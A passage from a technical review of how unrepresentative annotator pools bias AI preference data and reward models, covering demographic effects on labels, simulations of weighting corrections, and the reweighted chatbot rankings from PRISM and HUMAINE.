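Unlike opt-in panels, the two large surveys chose whom to invite. Facebook sampled its users and the Census Bureau randomly sampled households, but few of those invited responded. Ipsos recruited the Axios-Ipsos panel from random addresses and gave internet access to members who had none, so the poll's advantage may owe more to recruitment than to weighting. For anyone who hopes to rely on demographics, the Census Bureau's Household Pulse result is the more worrying of the two, because the survey adjusted for race and education and its estimate was still 14 points too high.

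The covariance formula given earlier explains why such large samples could be so wrong. If each person either responds once or not at all, it becomes

error = c × √((1 − f) / f) × σ_y

where c is the correlation across the population between responding and being vaccinated, f is the fraction of the population that responds, and σ_y is the standard deviation of the outcome. Delphi-Facebook reached about one American adult in a thousand each week, so the square root is about 32, and σ_y is close to 0.49. An error of 17 points then requires a correlation of only 0.011. Bradley and colleagues calculate that 250,000 responses with a defect of this kind can be no more accurate than a random sample of 10 people.

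In *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023), Mercer and Lau tested three opt-in samples and three panels recruited from random addresses against 28 benchmarks. After weighting, the average error was 5.8 points for the opt-in samples and 2.6 points for the address-recruited panels. Among adults under 30 and Hispanic adults, the opt-in error was around 11 points. Some of the opt-in error came from people who gave false answers, apparently to finish quickly and collect the payment. Giving more weight to a scarce group can make this worse, because anyone who falsely claims to belong to the group also gets more weight.

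## How far annotator demographics predict labels

Weighting annotators by age, sex or education changes a reward model only if people who differ in those traits prefer different responses. To measure whether they do, researchers need many people with recorded traits to judge the same items. In most preference data each item has one annotator, so the labels of older and younger annotators may differ only because they saw different prompts.

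The earliest research was on offensive language. In 2022, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that conservative annotators rated anti-Black statements as less toxic than other annotators did, but rated posts in African American English as more toxic (summarized in *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026). In 2023, Lora Aroyo and colleagues released DICES, a dataset about chatbot safety, one part of which contains 36,050 judgments by 104 annotators on 350 conversations (described in *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025). More recent studies estimate how much of the variation in labels annotator traits can explain.

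### A small share of the variance

In *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 US annotators rated the same 150 prompts. They judged how harmful it would be for an AI assistant to answer each prompt helpfully, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers deliberately included many borderline prompts. They recorded ten personal characteristics, including age, race, education, politics and experience of toxic behavior online, and condensed 21 psychological measures into three more.

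These 13 traits together explained 2.3% of the variance in the ratings. Including combinations of traits raised the figure to 6.9%. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved crime or harm to children, explained 27%. Ratings were higher among annotators who had encountered more toxicity online or used social media more, and lower among men, liberals and more educated people.

Annotator traits explain 2.3% of the variance, but this figure may understate their role. Li and colleagues point out that most of the variation lies between prompts, where no annotator trait could explain it. If 40% of the variance lay between prompts, traits would explain about 4% of the rest.

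The estimate could also be too high, because the traits vary across only 100 people. If lasting differences in how harshly people rate make up 20% of the variance, thirteen traits unrelated to harshness would explain about 13/99 of that by chance, or 2.6% of the total. The regression on traits also had no term for each annotator's harshness, so it treated 150 ratings from one person almost as if they came from 150 people. This makes the effects of individual traits look more certain than they are.

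Maurer and colleagues did include such a term when they analyzed four datasets of offensive, toxic or hateful comments. They analyzed two of these in full, one on offensiveness with 262 annotators and one on hate speech with 1,385, and found no clear effect of any annotator trait by itself in either. An earlier analysis of the offensiveness data had found demographic effects, and Maurer and colleagues suggest that giving each annotator a separate baseline may explain the difference. Their method shrinks small or uncertain effects toward zero, so the demographic effects could be real but too small to detect.

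Some of the variance in these studies would not affect a reward model. The annotators rated items one at a time, and someone who rates everything ten points higher than other people would still put two responses in the same order. A reward model learns only from differences between responses, so a group's general harshness cancels out. A group's share of the pool affects the reward model's scores only if the group reacts differently from others to particular content.

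### From variance explained to a shift in the average

A trait that explains 2% of the variance is nearly useless for guessing one person's label, but it can still move an average. As in the earlier two-group example, the shift is the change in one group's share multiplied by the gap between the groups. To get the gap from the variance explained, let D be the difference between the two groups' averages, s the standard deviation within each group, and q the first group's share of the people studied. The variance between groups is q(1 − q)D², so the share of variance explained is

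R² = q(1 − q)D² / [q(1 − q)D² + s²]

With two equal groups and an R² of 0.02, the difference between the group means, D, is 0.29 standard deviations. Moving from an 80/20 pool to a 50/50 one lowers the first group's share by 0.3, so the average label shifts by about 0.09 standard deviations.

When a choice between two responses splits the population evenly, the gap between the groups' probabilities is the square root of R². The table applies this to an annotator pool split 80/20 between two groups that are equal in size in the population. The correct reward gap is 0 in every row.

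| Variance explained by group | Gap in standard deviations | Groups' probabilities of choosing A | Error in the pool's average | Reward gap learned from the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 55% and 45% | 3 points | 0.12 |
| 2% | 0.29 | 57% and 43% | 4 points | 0.17 |
| 7% | 0.55 | 63% and 37% | 8 points | 0.32 |
| 16% | 0.87 | 70% and 30% | 12 points | 0.49 |

The bottom row is the two-group example from earlier sections. It assumes a trait that explains about seven times as much variance as all 13 traits together explained in the harm ratings. Developers can usually expect smaller corrections than that example implies.

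In the 2% row, someone who knew a person's group could guess that person's choice correctly 57% of the time, compared with 50% by tossing a coin. But individual differences largely cancel out when averaged over many people. With 1,000 annotators judging the pair once each, the standard error is 1.6 points, less than half the error from the mix of groups.

A 4-point difference will not change the winner if 90% of people prefer A, but on an evenly split pair, the pool's reward gap of 0.17 would multiply the odds of producing A by about 5.5 after training with the usual KL penalty at β = 0.1.

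Studies that find demographic differences in labels are compatible with studies that find demographics explain little of the variance. A 14-point gap between groups is large enough to detect with enough annotators and to bias a close comparison, yet it leaves 98% of the variance unexplained.

### Which items divide groups

An average over all pairs can also hide large gaps on a few of them. Suppose the groups choose A with probabilities of 70% and 30% on one pair in eight and agree on the rest. Averaged over all pairs, group membership explains 2% of the variance. The 80/20 pool is off by 12 points on the contested pairs and exactly right on the others. In a regression that gives group membership a single effect across all pairs, the estimated gap would be only 5 points, and group membership would explain 0.25% of the variance.

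Such a regression can miss the gaps entirely if they run in opposite directions. The conservative annotators in Sap's study were more lenient about one kind of post and stricter about another, so their average rating over both could have matched everyone else's.

Labels differ most clearly between demographic groups when the content concerns annotators' own group or touches on their politics. Orlikowski and colleagues say that demographic effects seem strongest when the content matches the annotator's group, as when LGBTQ annotators judge homophobic comments. In the offensiveness data that Maurer and colleagues analyzed, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings. In the hate-speech data, age mattered most at the political extremes, where older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger ones and older liberals gave higher ratings than younger ones.

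The harm ratings show a similar pattern, with small effects. Race had no clear effect overall, but White annotators' ratings responded more strongly to content about harm to children. On a prompt with two standard deviations more of this content than average, the gap between White annotators and others would change by roughly 0.15 standard deviations. Politics and sexual orientation had effects of about the same size on these prompts.

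Demographic groups seem to disagree less about everyday advice. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help write 2,262 dilemmas, such as whether a manager who fears layoffs should admit it to an anxious team. Each dilemma offered one action that expressed a trait, such as empathy or impulsiveness, and one that did not. For each dilemma, ten people from a pool of 550, mostly in the US and the UK, chose between the two actions.

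| Trait that the action expresses | US | England | Aged 18–34 | Aged 55 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 49% | 49% | 51% | 48% |
| Emotion regulation | 46% | 50% | 48% | 51% |
| Empathy | 42% | 42% | 47% | 42% |
| Impulsiveness | 41% | 43% | 43% | 41% |

The largest gap between any two age groups was 6 points, for empathy, between the youngest group and people aged 45 to 54. Shifting 30 percent of the sample from one of these groups to the other would change the overall average by less than 2 points. But each percentage is an average over hundreds of dilemmas, which can hide differences between them. Young people might favor the empathetic choice more often in disputes with a boss and less often in disputes with a parent, with little effect on the overall figures. With ten people per dilemma, Taubenfeld and colleagues could not reliably compare age groups on individual dilemmas.

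### Values, experience and attitudes to the item

Demographic traits partly stand in for values and experience, which may be more closely related to labels. Of the datasets Maurer and colleagues analyzed, D3CODE, which contains toxicity ratings by people in several countries, had the most annotators per item. They randomly divided its 4,309 annotators into two halves with similar traits and analyzed each half separately. The importance a person places on protecting vulnerable people from harm was the only characteristic that had a clear effect of its own in both halves.

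About half of the effects the method detected appeared in both halves of the annotator pool. Some of the others probably fell just short of the threshold in one half by chance. Still, two pools that match on demographics and label the same comments can show somewhat different patterns, which should worry a developer who plans to check only the weighted demographics.

Attitudes toward the particular comment predicted labels best. In the fourth dataset, the only annotator characteristics with clear effects in all three subsets the researchers analyzed were whether people were fine with seeing the comment and whether they thought a platform should remove it. This is unsurprising, because a person who wants a comment removed will usually call it toxic. These attitudes don't help with weighting, because a developer would need a new poll on every item to learn what share of the target population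 wants each comment removed.

General values and experiences are more practical if someone has measured them in the population. The World Values Survey, for example, covers religion, tradition and personal freedom in many countries. A developer could ask annotators some of its questions in the same wording and rake to the published totals. Experience of online toxicity, one of the strongest predictors of the harm ratings, would be harder to use unless a good national survey had included it. The Pew comparison of opt-in samples supports adding such questions.

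### Predicting a new annotator's labels

Developers who want a separate reward model for each group need their models to learn how traits relate to preferences. Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether language models can learn this relationship. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 US annotators rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. The datasets also recorded each annotator's age, gender, race and education. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict individual ratings, using the kind of prediction layer that reward models have. Some versions received only the text, while others also received the annotator's traits, an identification number, or both.

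Annotators' traits somewhat improved predictions for new texts rated by annotators from the training data. Identification numbers improved them much more, and adding traits to the numbers made no substantial difference. For annotators who were not in the training data, traits gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

The researchers explain this by noting that the gains in the first test went mainly to annotators whose combination of four traits was unique in the test data. There was no consistent gain for people who shared their traits with many others. The model had apparently used unusual combinations to identify individual annotators and learned their habits. A developer that tests a group-based reward model only on new prompts could wrongly conclude that it had learned what older women prefer, when it had learned what three particular women prefer. To avoid this, the developer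 can test the model on annotators whose labels were all excluded from training.

This is strong evidence against using four demographic traits to predict individuals' labels, but weaker evidence about group averages, because a 14-point gap between groups would barely improve individual predictions even if the model learned it perfectly. The datasets with a few hundred annotators also had few people with any given combination of traits for the model to learn from. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a contrary result from Eve Fleisig and colleagues (2023), who found that traits improved predictions and annotator identification numbers did not.

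People clearly differ in ways that a model can learn from their own labels. Li and colleagues gave 100 of a person's harm ratings to GPT-4.1 and asked it to predict that person's other 50. Its predictions were off by about 20 points out of 100 on average, compared with 25 points when it received the group's mean ratings instead. Such ratings help a chatbot adapt to the person who supplied them, but a developer has none from members of the public who never annotated.

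### Choices between responses in five countries

Most of the studies above use ratings of single texts, often from Americans. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) studied choices between chatbot responses in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling firm YouGov recruited 15,000 people in samples meant to be nationally representative. Each person chose among four responses to each of 20 everyday prompts. The researchers selected three of the four responses to differ in values. For example, the three might offer someone who is grieving religious comfort, secular comfort or a balance of the two.

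Preferences varied widely within every country. The typical person was near the middle of a scale from traditional to secular values, but each country had substantial numbers of people who leaned each way. The same was true of a second scale, from security to self-expression. Weighting by country would therefore correct only the differences between national averages, and getting the mix within each country right would depend on other traits or on chance.

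The survey also suggests that older datasets may underestimate how much groups disagree. Zhang and colleagues had 21 language models answer the same prompts. When they sampled four responses from one model in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases on average. Asking for four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%. Even the responses in PRISM, which came from 21 models, were too alike for standard training methods to learn preferences on these two scales. If both responses in a pair are secular, religious and secular annotators have no chance to disagree about religion. Weighting their choices cannot recover how they would have judged a religious response.

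Zhang and colleagues used the more varied responses to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. The dataset includes the annotators' country, age, gender, education and politics.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) used the English part of this dataset to find which features of a response appeal to different groups. Its method finds common differences between paired responses, has a language model describe them, and estimates how each affects a response's chance of being chosen. The appeal of cultural or spiritual reflections and of advice about sustainability varied with annotators' politics. Responses that favored traditional, cautious choices did better in some countries than in others. Preferences for paragraphs or lists varied with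 age, education and gender.

These results identify prompts where weighting might matter, but they come from significance tests, which do not measure the size of the gaps. In a dataset this large, even a tiny gap can be significant, and the tests treated repeated choices by one person as independent.

Differences between individuals were easier to see. Annotators on the whole strongly preferred lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. No other feature divided individuals as much.

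Annotators may choose a response for reasons unrelated to the value it seems to express. Responses that stressed sustainability were chosen 34 percentage points less often, even though 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political center or on the left. This is probably because sustainability was irrelevant to the request, for instance when someone had asked for ideas about what to wear to a formal event. If a developer assumed that left-leaning annotators would favor such responses and weighted by politics to correct for it, the developer could be adjusting for a preference that the labels do not contain.

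### Differences between whole annotator pools

Preferences can differ far more between entire datasets than between demographic groups. Movva and colleagues applied the same method to votes from Arena. A response that refused the request was 31 points less likely to win, the strongest effect of any feature they found there. In the data that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic, by contrast, going along with a violent or illegal request made a response 14 points less likely to win. Jokes and an informal tone helped a response on Arena and Reddit but hurt it in Anthropic's data, PRISM and Community Alignment.

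These differences carry over into reward models. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on Arena votes, and it chose the right response on only 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a standard test on which guessing would score 25%. They then reversed up to 1,000 votes in which a refusal had most clearly lost to an unsafe answer. Accuracy on the safety questions rose to 46.2%, and scores on the other parts of the test hardly changed.

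Who the annotators were doesn't explain all of this. Arena's visitors write their own prompts, so someone who asks for a sexual story and gets a refusal is judging whether the model did what they wanted. For part of the data, Anthropic's workers deliberately picked the more harmful response. The responses also came from different models.

Self-selection probably accounts for some of the gap, since a public website attracts people who want things that other chatbots refuse to write. But censuses don't measure that motive, and it may differ completely between two people of the same age, sex and education. To separate the effect of the people from that of the task, researchers would have to give both groups the same prompts, responses and instructions.

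## Simulated annotator pools with a known bias

A simulation lets researchers check a correction against a known answer. They decide how each type of annotator labels, build a pool with too many of one type, and see whether the correction recovers the result for the intended mix. Developers can't run this check on a real preference dataset because nobody knows what the whole target population would have chosen.

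### Copying labels from underrepresented annotators

Eckman and colleagues tested population-aligned instance replication (PAIR), which applies post-stratification weights by copying labels. They started with 3,000 English-language tweets that real people had labeled as offensive or not, and as hateful or not. For each tweet, they took 12 of the real labels and calculated p, the share that were "offensive".

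They then imagined a population with equal numbers of two types of people. Type A calls a tweet offensive with probability p − b and type B with probability p + b, with both probabilities kept between 0 and 1. The bias, b, ranged from 5 to 30 percentage points. At 30 points, a tweet that half of the real annotators found offensive would offend 20% of type A and 80% of type B. They drew simulated labels from these probabilities to make four datasets.

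| Dataset | Type A labels per tweet | Type B labels per tweet | Type A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| Skewed | 6 | 3 | 67% |
| More skewed | 9 | 3 | 75% |
| Corrected | 6 | 3, each used twice | 50% |

The corrected dataset comes from the skewed one, in which type A supplies 2/3 of the labels and type B supplies 1/3. Each type makes up 1/2 of the population, so the weights are (1/2) / (2/3) = 0.75 for type A and (1/2) / (1/3) = 1.5 for type B. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so multiplying both by 4/3 gives equivalent weights of 1 and 2. The corrected dataset therefore includes each type A label once and each type B label twice.

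The copies add no information. By Kish's formula, the 12 labels on each tweet in the corrected dataset have an effective sample size of 8, slightly less than the nine original labels. Copying also requires rounding the weights to whole numbers. If type A made up 58% of the pool, the scaled weights of 1 and 1.38 would both round to 1, and the method would change nothing. A developer could avoid this by scaling the weights up before rounding, which makes the dataset much larger, or by using the exact weights in the loss.

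Eckman and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on 2,000 tweets from each dataset and tested it on 500 others, averaging the results of five training runs. Their main measure was the gap between the model's average predicted probability and the average value of p across the test tweets. In the skewed pool, type A's excess share is 1/6 and the types differ by 2b, so by the earlier formula the model's average prediction should be too low by b/3, or 10 points at the largest bias. In the more skewed pool, it should be too low by b/2.

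For offensive language, the gap in the models trained on the two skewed datasets grew as the bias increased. The corrected model's gap did not grow and stayed close to the representative model's. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy for yes/no predictions, hardly differed between the four datasets. A shift of a few points changes a yes/no prediction only for tweets near the cutoff.

This success applies to the average over all tweets, where errors in opposite directions cancel. An earlier version of the paper wrongly described the measure as the average error on individual tweets, and the authors have since corrected this. When they calculated the error tweet by tweet, it followed the pattern of the F1 scores, which suggests copying made little difference to it. That is only weak evidence against the method, because p comes from 12 labels and has a standard error of up to 14 points. Noise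 of that size could hide most of the improvement.

Results for hate speech were unstable. When the bias was between 10 and 20 points, even the models trained on skewed data scored better than the representative one. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of hate speech combined with the design of their simulation. The choice of benchmark probably contributed too. If none of the real annotators called a tweet hateful, p is 0. With a bias of 20 points, type A still never calls it hateful, but type B does so 20% of the time, so the correct figure for the simulated population is 10%. The skewed pool gives 6.7%, which looks better than 10% only because the researchers compared both with the original p of 0. On tweets where p was between 40% and 60%, the limits of 0% and 100% don't apply, and the representative and corrected models seemed to do about equally well and better than the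 skewed ones.

The weights were bound to restore the right mix of labels because all the bias was between two annotator types that the researchers had recorded. The experiment adds evidence that a trained network's average predictions follow the corrected mix. This was uncertain because earlier studies had found that such weights sometimes do not affect deep networks. But every tweet had labels from both types, so copying could change the balance between conflicting labels on the same text. Copying cannot do this for the many preference pairs that have only one label.

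### Users who respond mainly when they are unhappy

A simulation can also include bias within the recorded groups. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) studies the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that a few chatbot users leave. Unhappy users are more likely to leave a rating, so the average makes the chatbot look worse than it is.

They took 20,000 responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored responses from 1 to 10, and counted a score of 7 or more as a satisfied user. This made 62.5% of users satisfied. They sorted the prompts into 18 topics and dropped about half of the data because it fitted none of them. In the simulation, satisfied users left feedback between 2% and 12% of the time, depending on the topic. For dissatisfied users, this rate was multiplied by a factor that also varied by topic, from 1 up to a maximum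 that the researchers set. The table shows the error in each estimate of the satisfied share, in percentage points.

| Maximum factor for dissatisfied users | No correction | Weighted by topic | Weighted by topic, with assumptions about response rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 26.1 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 32.8 | 12.9 |

(The paper's abstract gives the uncorrected error as 25 to 43 points, which doesn't match the first two rows of its own results.)

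Multilevel post-stratification by topic was nearly exact when response rates depended only on topic. When response rates also depended on satisfaction, it removed only about a quarter of the error. The remaining bias was within groups, which reweighting cannot correct, as in the earlier screening test that passed candidates according to their answers.

It is impossible to tell from the ratings alone how much more likely dissatisfied users are to respond than satisfied ones. Suppose 1,000 conversations on one topic produce 30 thumbs-up and 70 thumbs-down. These counts would result if 60% of users were satisfied and responded 5% of the time while the rest responded 17.5% of the time, but also if only 30% were satisfied and everyone responded 10% of the time.

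The last column of the table therefore relies on the prior assumptions that satisfied users respond about 7% of the time (typical range 4% to 11%) and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to respond (typical range 1.4 to 4.6). The model has only a very weak prior on the share of satisfied users. The researchers also tried four other Bayesian models without these assumptions, which missed by 22 to 33 points when the maximum factor was 10.

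The simulation favored the correction because satisfied users responded 7% of the time on average, exactly as assumed. The correction did best in the two middle rows, where the typical factor (1.7 and 3.2) was closest to 2.5. When dissatisfied users were no more likely to respond than satisfied users, the correction made a nearly correct estimate much worse. In 50 simulations with a maximum factor of 10, the model's 95% interval always contained the true share, but it typically spanned 40 percentage points.

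Outside a simulation, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest estimating these numbers from a company's dashboard, but converting its counts into response rates requires knowing how many users are satisfied. They assume that half are. If 5% of conversations get a thumbs-up and 10% a thumbs-down, this assumption gives response rates of 10% for satisfied users and 20% for dissatisfied users, a factor of 2. With those values, the model's estimate of the share of satisfied users is near 50%, the figure they assumed. The dashboard would look identical if 80% of users were satisfied and responded 6.25% of the time, and dissatisfied users responded 8 times as often.

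They argue that this is not circular because their assumed ranges cover any plausible level of satisfaction. But wide ranges widen the interval without moving its center toward the truth. They also suggest checking the estimate against a small set of conversations whose quality people have judged, which is better because it supplies new information. For annotator pools, the equivalent would be collecting labels from a random sample of people who normally decline to give them.

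### Language models in place of annotators

Other simulations give made-up people demographic traits and let a language model decide what they prefer. Berber and Oğuztüzün, in *Who Benefits from Alignment?*, created 5,000 "villagers" with ages, incomes and education levels based on US census figures. For each villager and each of ten everyday problems, a language model wrote one answer the villager would choose and one they would reject. The researchers then trained Llama 3 8B on the resulting 50,000 pairs with DPO. They found that training helped more educated villagers more, but by less than 0.001 per education level on a 0-to-1 scale. They had also used Llama 3 to simulate the villagers and judge the results. The study did not skew the pool or apply weights, so it doesn't test a correction.

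A study that did both would probably overstate how well demographic weighting works. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, gave two language models descriptions of 14,000 real respondents to the European Social Survey and had them answer 15 attitude questions as those people. The traits in the descriptions, which included personal values, explained 19% of the variance in the real answers. On the same scale, they explained 62% of the variance in Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers and 47% in GPT-5-mini's. Asking a model the same question again added variation equal to only 12% of what the traits left unexplained in real people's answers.

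In a simulated pool, ignorability within cells is close to true by construction, because simulated people with the same traits give much the same answer. Real people with the same traits differ a good deal, so those who volunteer may be unusual even within their cell.

The models also get group averages wrong. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), simulated answers for 30 demographic cells were off by 5 to 12 points on average, depending on the model and the answer format. Using the national figure for every cell gave a smaller average error of just under 5 points.

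### What changes with comparisons

The bias in the PAIR experiment is that some annotators are harsher than others overall, which cancels out when they compare two responses. The measure on which PAIR did well would also be uninformative for a reward model, because the order of responses in a pair is arbitrary and the average probability of choosing the first is about 50% whoever the annotators are. A correction for a reward model has to change each pair's score gap by the right amount.

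The next table applies the skewed pool from the PAIR experiment to comparisons. Type A chooses the first response 20 points less often than the population average and type B 20 points more often, so the pool's average rate of choosing the first response is 6.7 points too low.

| Population choosing the first response | Correct reward gap | Pool choosing the first response | Reward gap learned from the pool |
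|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.08 | 45.3% | −0.19 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 48.3% | −0.07 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 53.3% | 0.13 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 68.3% | 0.77 |

The pool reverses the ranking whenever the population's preference for the first response is below 56.7%. In the 55% row, training on the population's gap with the usual penalty at 0.1 should multiply the odds of producing the first response by about 7, while training on the pool's gap would roughly halve them.

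Reward models are usually tested on how often they pick the response that an annotator preferred, which could hide a wrong ranking. On the 55% pair, a model with the wrong ranking agrees with 45% of the population instead of 55%, and this difference barely changes the average over many pairs with large majorities. If the test labels come from the same skewed pool, the uncorrected model will score slightly better than the corrected one.

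Close pairs are also harder to learn. In simulations with known scores, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) reports higher accuracy when the smallest gaps between scores were larger, especially with few comparisons. A developer would therefore need plenty of data on close pairs, where the correction matters most.

The population shares may need to be very accurate too. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which most people slightly prefer one response and a minority strongly prefers the other. Suppose the majority chooses its favorite 73% of the time and the minority never chooses that response. The majority's favorite then gets 51% of choices if the majority is 70% of the population, but just under 50% if it is 68%, so an error of two percentage points in the population shares would reverse the ranking.

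Aouad and colleagues would favor the minority's response in both cases, because they want to recover the average strength of preference. They also used language models imitating real users to simulate preference data. The standard method disagreed with the simulated users' average preference 12% of the time, and their method reduced this to 8%. These errors come from how each method combines preferences, not from an unrepresentative pool.

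Simulations also record each annotator's group without extra work. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) shows that pairwise choices alone are not enough to determine the sizes of the groups that made them, so a developer that never recorded its annotators' traits cannot recover the mix from the labels. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) simulates comparisons from two groups in a 20:80 ratio and uses versions of DPO that weight the groups, but its aim is to protect the group that the model serves worst. A closer counterpart to the PAIR experiment would give each pair a single label, let the groups disagree only about certain features, and compare the corrected score gaps on close pairs with those from a representative pool.

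## Chatbot ratings recomputed for other populations

Two large projects, PRISM and HUMAINE, recorded the traits of people who rated real chatbots, so researchers can check how a ranking changes with different raters. Unlike simulations, these projects have no known right answer to compare with, but their disagreements come from real people. Both recruited through Prolific, a company that supplies paid participants for online studies.

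### Who picks the chatbot in PRISM

In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Participants first answered a survey about their background and values, and 1,396 of them then held 8,011 conversations with 21 chatbots. The researchers asked each person for two conversations on any subject, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial where they live. Up to four chatbots answered each opening message, in about 50 words each. The participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100.

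For the US and the UK, Prolific supplied samples of at least 300 people matched to simplified census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. These samples were still somewhat skewed compared with recent census data, and the researchers corrected only part of the skew. For the rest of the world, they ran 33 national studies, with quotas to keep the regions similar in size. All participants spoke English, and as a group they were disproportionately White, Western and educated.

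A chatbot's rank depended on who rated it. PaLM 2, which came second overall, fell four places among US participants. Llama 2 7B fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. Some of these moves are probably due to chance. When Kirk and colleagues drew 100 participants at random, the top ten chatbots were nearly tied, so a small regional group could easily shift a chatbot several places even if the group's preferences were typical. Rank also depended on the type of conversation. Zephyr 7B did much better in controversial conversations than in unguided ones, and Claude 2 did the reverse.

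The researchers then tested what happens when one set of people chooses a chatbot for everyone. They repeatedly drew a panel from the US and UK samples, chose the chatbot it rated highest on average, and measured how well that chatbot suited the whole sample and particular groups within it. Some panels were 10, 20, 50 or 100 people drawn at random. Others consisted of 100 men, 100 White people, or 100 people aged 45 or over.

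Smaller panels were more likely to pick a chatbot that the whole sample rated lower. In the US, panels of men made worse choices for the whole sample than random panels of the same size, and a panel drawn from one group tended to choose badly for people outside it. Weighting could not have corrected the panels of men, because they contained no women. The experiment may exaggerate these gaps somewhat, because the panels came from the same samples that supplied the test ratings. A random panel therefore had members in every test group, while a panel of men had none among the women.

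Panels of White people were an exception, choosing better than random panels for the US sample as a whole but worse for people who were not White. One possible reason is that White participants were the majority and agreed with one another more than a mixed panel would, so a panel of 100 of them identified the majority's favorite more reliably.

The most popular chatbot in the US sample came first 45% of the time when it was among the opening answers, compared with the 25% expected by chance with four answers. An overall ranking also hides how dissatisfaction is distributed. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) constructs two sets of users who rank six chatbots, a to f. In the divided set, 60% of users rank them from a to f and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. In the mixed set, tastes are more varied. Every pair of chatbots gets the same result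 in both sets, so a Bradley-Terry ranking puts a, b and c on top in both. Those three include every user's favorite in the mixed set, but they are the three that 40% of users like least in the divided set. Recording users' traits would reveal this split only if the traits differed between the two groups.

### HUMAINE's weighted ranking

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, by Nora Petrova, Andrew Gordon and Enzo Blindow, describes HUMAINE, which weights subgroups into a single population ranking. Kirk and colleagues compared subgroups without combining them this way. For HUMAINE, 23,404 participants in the US and the UK compared 28 chatbots. Each person chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous chatbots for at least three turns. They then picked the better one, or declared a tie, on four qualities and overall. The dataset contains 119,890 of these judgments, from about 24,000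 comparisons, so most people made only one comparison.

The researchers recruited similar numbers of people from each of 22 groups, defined by age, ethnicity or political affiliation within each country. Small groups are therefore heavily overrepresented in the data, and the weights have to correct for this. Within each group, an algorithm chose the pairs of chatbots whose result was hardest to predict.

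The statistical model gives each chatbot a base skill, θ, and an adjustment, u, for each demographic group. For a participant who compares chatbots A and B, the advantage of A is

η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B) / √3

Here u_A is the sum of A's adjustments for the participant's age group, ethnic group and political group. Dividing by √3 keeps the combined effect of three traits on the same scale as the effect of one. The chances of the three outcomes are

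P(A wins) = e^η / Z,  P(tie) = ν / Z,  P(B wins) = e^(−η) / Z,  with Z = e^η + e^(−η) + ν

where ν sets how common ties are. If ties are left out, this is the Bradley-Terry model with a score gap of 2η.

The model uses the same partial pooling as MRP. For each trait, it estimates from the data a parameter, τ, that controls how large the trait's adjustments can be. The researchers initially assume that τ is about 0.08 on average. At that value, a group's chance of choosing one of two evenly matched chatbots would typically differ from the average by about 3 percentage points, so larger differences appear only where the data support them.

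A chatbot's skill in the population is then

θ_pop = θ + (Σ w_age u_age + Σ w_eth u_eth + Σ w_pol u_pol) / √3

where each w is a group's share of the population. The published score is the number of points a chatbot with this skill would expect from playing every other chatbot once, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 chatbots. On average, a chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. If group rankings were unrelated to the overall ranking, the average difference would be about 9 places. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups. Older people also declared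 ties slightly more often, 12.5% of the time, against 9.7% for the youngest group.

Chance could account for some of this, because many of the lower-ranked chatbots were statistically indistinguishable. But the strata were similar in size, so chance alone is unlikely to explain why age mattered about twice as much as ethnicity. The order of the two smaller effects is less certain. The project's earlier Hugging Face post, *HUMAINE* (2025), covered 27 chatbots and described more disagreement between ethnic groups than between political groups.

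### How far the weights moved the ranking

Neither the paper nor the post gives an unweighted ranking, so they do not show how much the census weights changed any chatbot's position. The post says only that demographic differences were too small to "fundamentally alter the top-level rankings".

A rough calculation suggests that weighting by age changed the ratings very little. The adjustments for each trait average zero across its groups, so the base skill describes a population with equal numbers in every group. US adults are close to evenly split by age, with 29% aged 18 to 34, 33% aged 35 to 54, and 38% older, according to census figures in *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes*. Suppose a chatbot wins 55% of its comparisons among the youngest group, 50% in the middle group, and 45% among the oldest. Its average is 50% with equal groups and 49.6% with census shares.

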